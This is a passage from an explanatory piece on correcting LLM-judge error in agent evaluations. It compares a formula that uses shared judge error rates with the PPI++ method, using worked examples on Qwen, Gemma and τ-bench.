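The difference between the judge's true-pass and false-pass rates was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using the same error rates for both models made the wrong result worse. Separate rates removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

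PPI++, an alternative from 2023, starts from the human labels:

estimate = success rate in the labelled sample + weight × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate on the labelled sample)

The weight depends on how good the judge is. For the τ-bench judge, it would be about 0.025, so one extra pass would move the estimate by 0.04 points instead of 60. The method is safe with a bad judge because it gives the verdicts almost no weight, so the judge also contributes almost nothing. For Sonnet with the security rubric, the weight would be about 0.74.

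PPI++ got the direction right in biology but overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval excluded the true value. In such cases, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a better formula. He recommends publishing both of the judge's error rates for each system, with confidence intervals. Even this check isn't sufficient, because on maths questions the judge showed no significant difference in quality between the two models, yet the formula with shared rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost exactly level.

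The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled outputs and the new ones. PPI++ assumes that the labelled sample has the same share of successes as the full set, and Lee and colleagues show that its basic version is biased when the shares differ. A developer can meet the second condition by labelling a random sample of each system's outputs, but has no comparable way to make a judge err equally often on two agents that write differently. PPI++ is therefore the safer choice for comparing agents, although every new agent needs its own labels.
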